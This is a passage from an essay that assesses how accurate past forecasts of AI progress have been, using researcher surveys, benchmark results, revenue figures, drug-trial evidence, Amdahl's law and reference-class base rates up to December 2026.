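Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored two surveys of AI researchers, both organised by Katja Grace, that asked identical questions about 32 milestones. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well. Their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and they correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. The researchers who answered in 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates and none arrived late. Five of the nine arrived with ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed,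 though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

The count of nine milestones early and none late is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it looks. None of the dates given in 2022 had passed when Alexander wrote in 2023, so no milestone could have counted as late. Eight of the nine are better evidence, since the researchers had given each less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so early, and only about three of the 32 milestones would normally do so. Some of the eight had happened before the survey, so part of the problem was that researchers had not kept up with their own field.

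Alexander's explanation is that people give the number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. This habit does no harm until the event is close. The typical predicted date moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart.

The forecasts that missed by the most were about mathematics. In 2016 researchers gave 2066 as the year when AI would prove theorems worthy of the top journals, and in 2022 they gave 2037. Experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium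 Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, 21 months later.

That last comparison comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23 per cent on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, but it had scored 53 per cent by the end of 2025. Both predictions were more optimistic than most. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts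 did better, and the heads of AI companies were the only group to overestimate it, by a little.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that it would continue at a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he expected a score that had risen from 2 to 4 per cent to keep rising by a couple of points at a time, when a score at that stage more naturally keeps doubling.

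His first reason weakens the evidence somewhat. Anyone who expected a return to the older trend was wrong on nearly every test at once, so the many misses may reflect a single surprise. Todd's formal record is also better than his title suggests. Three of his forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and two were far too slow. His prediction of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

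Forecasters who already expected fast progress predicted 2025's AI results fairly accurately. At the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
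|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on an ordinary computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

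Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, and in July they raised that figure to about 75 per cent. However, their scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

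Forecasts about society have done worse than forecasts about the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and AI assistants. Nardo (2026) judges in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that these technical predictions held up, while most of those about politics and culture did not.

So the reply is right about capability. Doubts that AI will pass some test by a certain date have fared badly since 2019. But Narayanan and Kapoor never relied on capability stalling, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The best evidence against them is revenue, which has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion a year in July 2026. That is extraordinary growth for two companies, but the total is less than a tenth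 of 1 per cent of the world economy.

### What AI had done by December 2026

Capability is the easiest part to judge. In the few months to October, AI solved hundreds of important open problems, according to Todd, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. On a strict reading, Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would prove an important theorem came true 59 years late.

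Results in other sciences are impressive but less complete. In September Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that a biologist called the finding essentially the same as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, though he did not allege deliberate copying. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes did, and biologists will have to do experiments to find out.

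Cost has been much less of an obstacle for AI than for reactors or the Shuttle. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how a model working with one researcher broke much of the protection of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, because other experts could check the attack on paper and no factory, patient or regulator was involved. In medicine, computing is a small part of the expense, since a large clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars whether or not AI designed the drug.

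AI is widely used in the United States, but not heavily. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) calls this adoption "the most normal way imaginable". In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects a revolution but thinks it could take a century, and he calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" so far.

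These surveys don't show whether adoption is slow. A quarter of businesses were using AI four years after ChatGPT's release, which is much faster than electric motors spread, but the surveys count a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its work around AI or bought one subscription. Profits are a better sign of how deep the change goes. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than the year before.

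Amodei and Hassabis care most about health, where there is little to report yet. The best-known drug that AI both found a target for and designed is rentosertib, for a fatal scarring of the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the 17 on placebo. These results are encouraging, but the groups were tiny and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, had succeeded in two large late-stage trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends partly on how the label is defined, as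 it did for nanotechnology.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted the results up to 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules, 21 passed the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second stage, where a drug has to show signs of working, 4 of 10 passed, which is about normal. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that AI had improved the design of molecules but not yet the choice of targets.

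### The bottleneck formula

A formula from computer engineering, usually called Amdahl's law, shows how much a slow step matters:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and k is how many times faster that work gets. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. If AI makes 90 per cent of a project a hundred times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its original time, so it goes about 9 times faster.

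| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if k = 10 | If k = 100 | If that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A century of progress in a decade would be a tenfold speed-up. To achieve it, AI would have to speed up more than 90 per cent of the work, however clever it became. That seems possible in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof as well as find one. But 25 Fields Medal winners argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that the real goal is understanding, and people don't understand a proof any faster just because a machine wrote it quickly.

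Medicine is much further from 90 per cent. Suppose a drug takes ten years, three for design and laboratory work and seven for trials and approval. If AI makes the first three years of work a hundred times faster, the drug still takes just over seven years, so the whole process is about 1.4 times faster.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and a research group at MIT. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which is a speed-up of about 1.2 times for someone who works 40 hours. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and about 25 per cent that it had shrunk, as one would expect if AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and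 checking. Google stands to gain from the finding that AI saves time, but hardly from the finding about backlogs.

Amodei acknowledged this problem in his essay, listing several limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of cells and machines, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and customs, and physics. But he argued that intelligence gets around most of these limits over time. An AI might replace a slow animal experiment with a quick one in a dish, or invent an instrument that makes the missing data easy to collect.

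He similarly thinks that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistically, he is partly right. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. But patients still have to be followed for long enough. The gene-editing treatment Casgevy worked so well that 31 patients were almost enough to prove it, yet doctors first gave it to an American with sickle cell disease in 2019 and regulators did not approve it until late 2023. The COVID-19 vaccines were faster because developers overlapped the stages at great expense and because infections were widespread. The formula assumes that stages happen in sequence and that each involves a fixed amount of work, so changing the procedure can save more time than it predicts. AI might help design such procedures, but legislatures and regulators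 would have to adopt them.

Running more projects at once could also speed up progress, even if each took as long as it does now. If AI let companies test ten times as many drugs at once, and they could find enough patients, ten times as many might reach the market each year, though not for the first seven years. Tripling the share of drugs that get from first trials to approval, now 9 per cent, would also triple the number of new drugs, without more trials.

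Running more projects at once cannot replace what researchers learn from one project before starting the next. A century has room for ten rounds of ten-year projects, each building on the results of the last, while a decade has room for only one round of seven-year projects. Amodei's forecast for biology therefore depends on trials becoming much shorter, or on AI predicting their results well enough for researchers to start the next round before the last one ends, and neither had happened by December 2026.

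### How the choice of comparison changes the odds

A forecaster can get almost any base rate for AI promises by choosing the reference class. Sceptics who list only failures get zero. A more balanced list has eighteen promises, all made since 1945, that named a checkable result. Five came true on time: a Moon landing by 1970, 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, the human genome by 2005, the first COVID-19 vaccines by January 2021 and solar electricity at 6 cents by 2020. The eradication of smallpox was ten months late.

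The other twelve promises failed or came true many years late. In computing, they were machine translation by 1959, a computer chess champion by 1967, Japanese computers that converse by the early 1990s, and AI better than radiologists by 2021. In transport and energy, they were 400 supersonic airliners by 1975, Shuttle flights for $13 million at most, solar panels at 50 cents a watt by 1985, 825 gigawatts of American nuclear power by 2000, and most Lyft rides driverless by 2021. In medicine, they were a halved age-adjusted cancer death rate by 2000, an end to polio by 2000, and gene-based drugs for common diseases by 2020.

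| Reference class | Came true on time | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Promises chosen because they failed | None | 0% |
| Eighteen promises since 1945 | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| Prominent AI predictions settled by September 2026 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Median forecasts of AI test scores for the end of 2025 | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The third row comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades what it calls the loudest predictions. The one prediction that came true was the Olympiad gold medal. The failed predictions were Hinton's about radiologists, Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The last row counts the five tests in Epoch AI's comparison, and a forecast counts as true if AI matched or beat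 it.

The last two rows cover the same technology over nearly the same years, but one base rate is four times the other. Luck could explain the gap, since each row has only five cases, but the type of prediction also helps explain it. Famous people attract attention by predicting startling things, mostly about jobs and society, while the survey asked several hundred people for a middle estimate of a test score.

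The 28 per cent figure is no more reliable. The eighteen were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 10 to 53 per cent.

Amodei's forecast is mainly about disease, so a narrower class of promises about disease would be a more relevant comparison. Only three of the eighteen promised that a disease would decline or disappear by a certain date. Smallpox was eradicated nearly on time, but the cancer and polio campaigns missed their targets by decades. Three cases are too few for a percentage, and none of those campaigns had anything like AI to help with the research. But a lack of research did not hold up the polio campaign, which already had a working vaccine.
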